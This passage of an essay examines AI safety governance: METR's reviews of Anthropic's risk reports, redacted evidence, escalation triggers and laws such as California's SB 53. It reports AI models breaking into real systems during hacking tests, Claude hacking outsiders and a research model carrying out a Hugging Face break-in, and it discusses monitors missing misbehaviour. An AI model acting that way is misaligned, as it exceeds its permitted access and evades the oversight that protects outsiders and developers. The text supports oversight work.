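Earlier versions of the policy gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches to a Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned that officer. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar. Anonymity helps staff who might be afraid to report, but the channel covers only breaches of the policy, which excludes an odd test result.

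Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version that METR compared, is based on "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a case that it is safe to release, and a governance body decides whether the case is adequate. Google DeepMind has extended this to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. The framework mainly guards against failing to notice that a model has become dangerous. It gives much less detail than Anthropic's policy does about how an employee reports a breach or what happens to a reviewer's dissent. Employees may well have other channels, but outsiders can't judge them from the framework.

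### What the word "low" left out

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that rating for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

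Reporting only that both organisations considered the risk low is another example of uncertainty absorption, because it omits the most important point, which is why the risk is low. The rating may still hold for the next model if it depends on good safeguards, but it could stop holding as soon as a stronger model arrives if it depends on current models being too weak.

The published report also left out examples that METR saw in the internal version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the evidence available to outside readers was misleading as well as incomplete.

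That can happen even when every published example is accurate. Suppose a company's monitoring catches 12 of 20 cases of misbehaviour. The company withholds eight cases as sensitive, including six that the monitoring missed. The public then sees 10 catches in 12 cases, or 83%, when the true rate is 60%. The company may have a good reason to withhold missed cases, since describing them can show people how to avoid the monitoring. It could still publish the total number of catches and misses.

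METR's reviewers also worked from a summary. They based their review, which they described as relatively lightweight, entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not see anything that staff had left out of it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

METR has since had more access. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and workspace, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

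As METR gained more access, it also saw more evidence that it could not publish. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the information could help other developers move faster. By contrast, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged the redactions justified on balance.

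METR could at least disclose that redactions had affected its findings. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. Similarly, a tester at an AI company could write "some logs missing" in a summary even when there is no room to explain why.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. People with the same evidence can disagree about whether a trigger has been met, so applying a written trigger still takes judgement. METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion,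 though the risk could still have been low.

Preparing for a review can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models gained access to real systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. No escalation rule could have helped with the January incident for seven months, because nobody knew it had happened.

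Readers can also miss a signal that a company publishes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that most coverage of the August report led on the change in the overall rating from "very low" to "low". A later section of the report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months. Anthropic did not hide this, but a journalist with little time would naturally start with the overall rating.

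### What the laws require

Until recently, a developer could drop any of these promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors receive the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly.

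| Law | Duty | Loss it guards against | Does it reach models used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Anonymous channel, updates to the reporter, quarterly reports to directors | Fear, a sense of futility, and managers who filter | Yes, if the concern meets the law's test |
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | A warning that stays inside one company | Yes, but for few kinds of incident |
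| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same, and delay | Probably, because it largely follows California's law |
| Illinois, SB 315, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Promises that nobody checks | Depends on what the company's framework covers |
| European Union, code of practice | Promote a healthy risk culture and report serious incidents | Silence among staff | Doubtful if the company never puts the model on the market |

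California's channel addresses two of the reasons for silence that Milliken's interviewees gave, since anonymity reduces fear and the updates show that somebody is listening. The quarterly reports also bypass the managers in between. But the channel is for staff whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents, and their concern must be about a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester who has seen three odd runs could not honestly claim to know of a specific danger. The company can accept vaguer concerns through the same channel, and would need to do so to pick up weak signals.

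The 15-day rule is narrow too. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and excludes tests designed to provoke this. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so whether it counted would depend on how the fourth category is interpreted. The agents' message board in May would almost certainly not have counted.

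New York's 72-hour deadline will get news to the authorities sooner, before a company has had time to settle on one account of what happened. But in either state, the deadline starts to run only once somebody has recognised an incident, so a shorter one does not reduce the weeks an ambiguous sign may spend passing between teams before then.

California also tells other developers little of what it learns. The state will publish an annual summary with identifying details removed, so a developer could repeat another company's mistake months before reading about it. NASA's aviation reporting system, by contrast, can send out an alert while a hazard still exists.

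SB 53 covers internal models more fully than its incident rule suggests. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of models getting around oversight, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. However, the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a stronger model that isn't covered.

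How much a framework binds a company depends on what the company puts in it. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a compliance framework separate from its scaling policy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, objects that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, since a company may make fewer promises if the law requires it to keep them all. But if Calvin is right, the state can't enforce Anthropic's promises about internal deployment, which matter most for an unreleased model.

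The Illinois audits have a related problem, which is that an auditor can check whether a company held the meetings it promised but has no agreed method for checking whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could test. Cotra wants them to publish their evidence so that a wider group can work out what good standards would be. Audits could help with lost signals even before there is an agreed way to check a model's safety. An auditor could pick 20 old alerts at random and trace who received each one, what they wrote and whether anyone replied.

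The European code of practice comes closest to the habits that field researchers have described. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include staff who can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. Detert and Edmondson's research suggests that good survey answers can mislead, but a company that has changed nothing will find it harder to prove that its managers act on reports.

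The duties behind the code may not cover some important models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI never placed the research model that carried out most of the break-in on the market. The Act's preamble leaves out models used purely for internal processes, unless these are essential to a product or service that others receive. A regulator could argue that a model used to build or test the next product is essential to it, but a company could reasonably dispute this.

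### Paperwork, caution and surprises

Any of these rules can become mere paperwork. A risk report takes months of work by people who might otherwise be looking at test results, and executives may treat its completion as proof of safety. NASA had forms, reviews and a launch constraint for the O-rings, and waived the constraint six times. But METR could identify the weak points in Anthropic's argument only because Anthropic had written it down. The rules are most likely to become mere paperwork when nobody outside the team that writes a document has the time or the standing to disagree with it.

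Legal duties can also make people write less. General Motors taught its staff to avoid words such as "defect", and some of the organisations in Martelaro's interviews preferred not to look for hazards they might be liable for. An AI company's lawyers could advise testers to telephone instead of writing "possible loss of control" in a message that a court might read. Anthropic plans to gather logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by employees. Such a system could connect weak findings from different teams, but it could also lead those teams to discuss their doubts in person instead of in writing.

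Calvin also objects to the wording of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents where Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Both explanations could be partly true, but someone who reads only about a misconfiguration will check the settings and not the model.

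Lawmakers can reduce this caution by making disclosure less risky. SB 53 protects staff from retaliation and keeps incident reports out of public records requests. American pilots also usually avoid a penalty if they promptly and honestly report their own mistakes, but SB 53 offers no similar protection. Extending such protection to near misses at AI companies would require limits, or a company could use a quick report to excuse negligence.

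The objection that triggers miss unforeseen problems is harder to answer. OpenAI's examples of behaviour that should trigger escalation (getting around boundaries, coordinating across agents and defeating another company's security) all describe what happened in July. They would probably catch a repeat, but the next problem may look different, and staff with a detailed list may be more inclined to think that anything not on it can wait. OpenAI does plan audits to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the protocol is supposed to draw on employees' observations as well as automated alerts.

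A company could also write a trigger for unexplained results instead of for a particular hazard. For example, if nobody has explained an odd result within seven days, the tester's note goes to the advisory group unchanged. Nobody has to decide in advance what the result might mean, and a lead who thinks it is probably nothing doesn't have to defend sending it. If this produced 50 notes a week, the group could read ten at random and have a safety team sort the rest. OpenAI's half-hour rule for urgent alerts already works this way, since it requires staff to act when they don't know what is going on.
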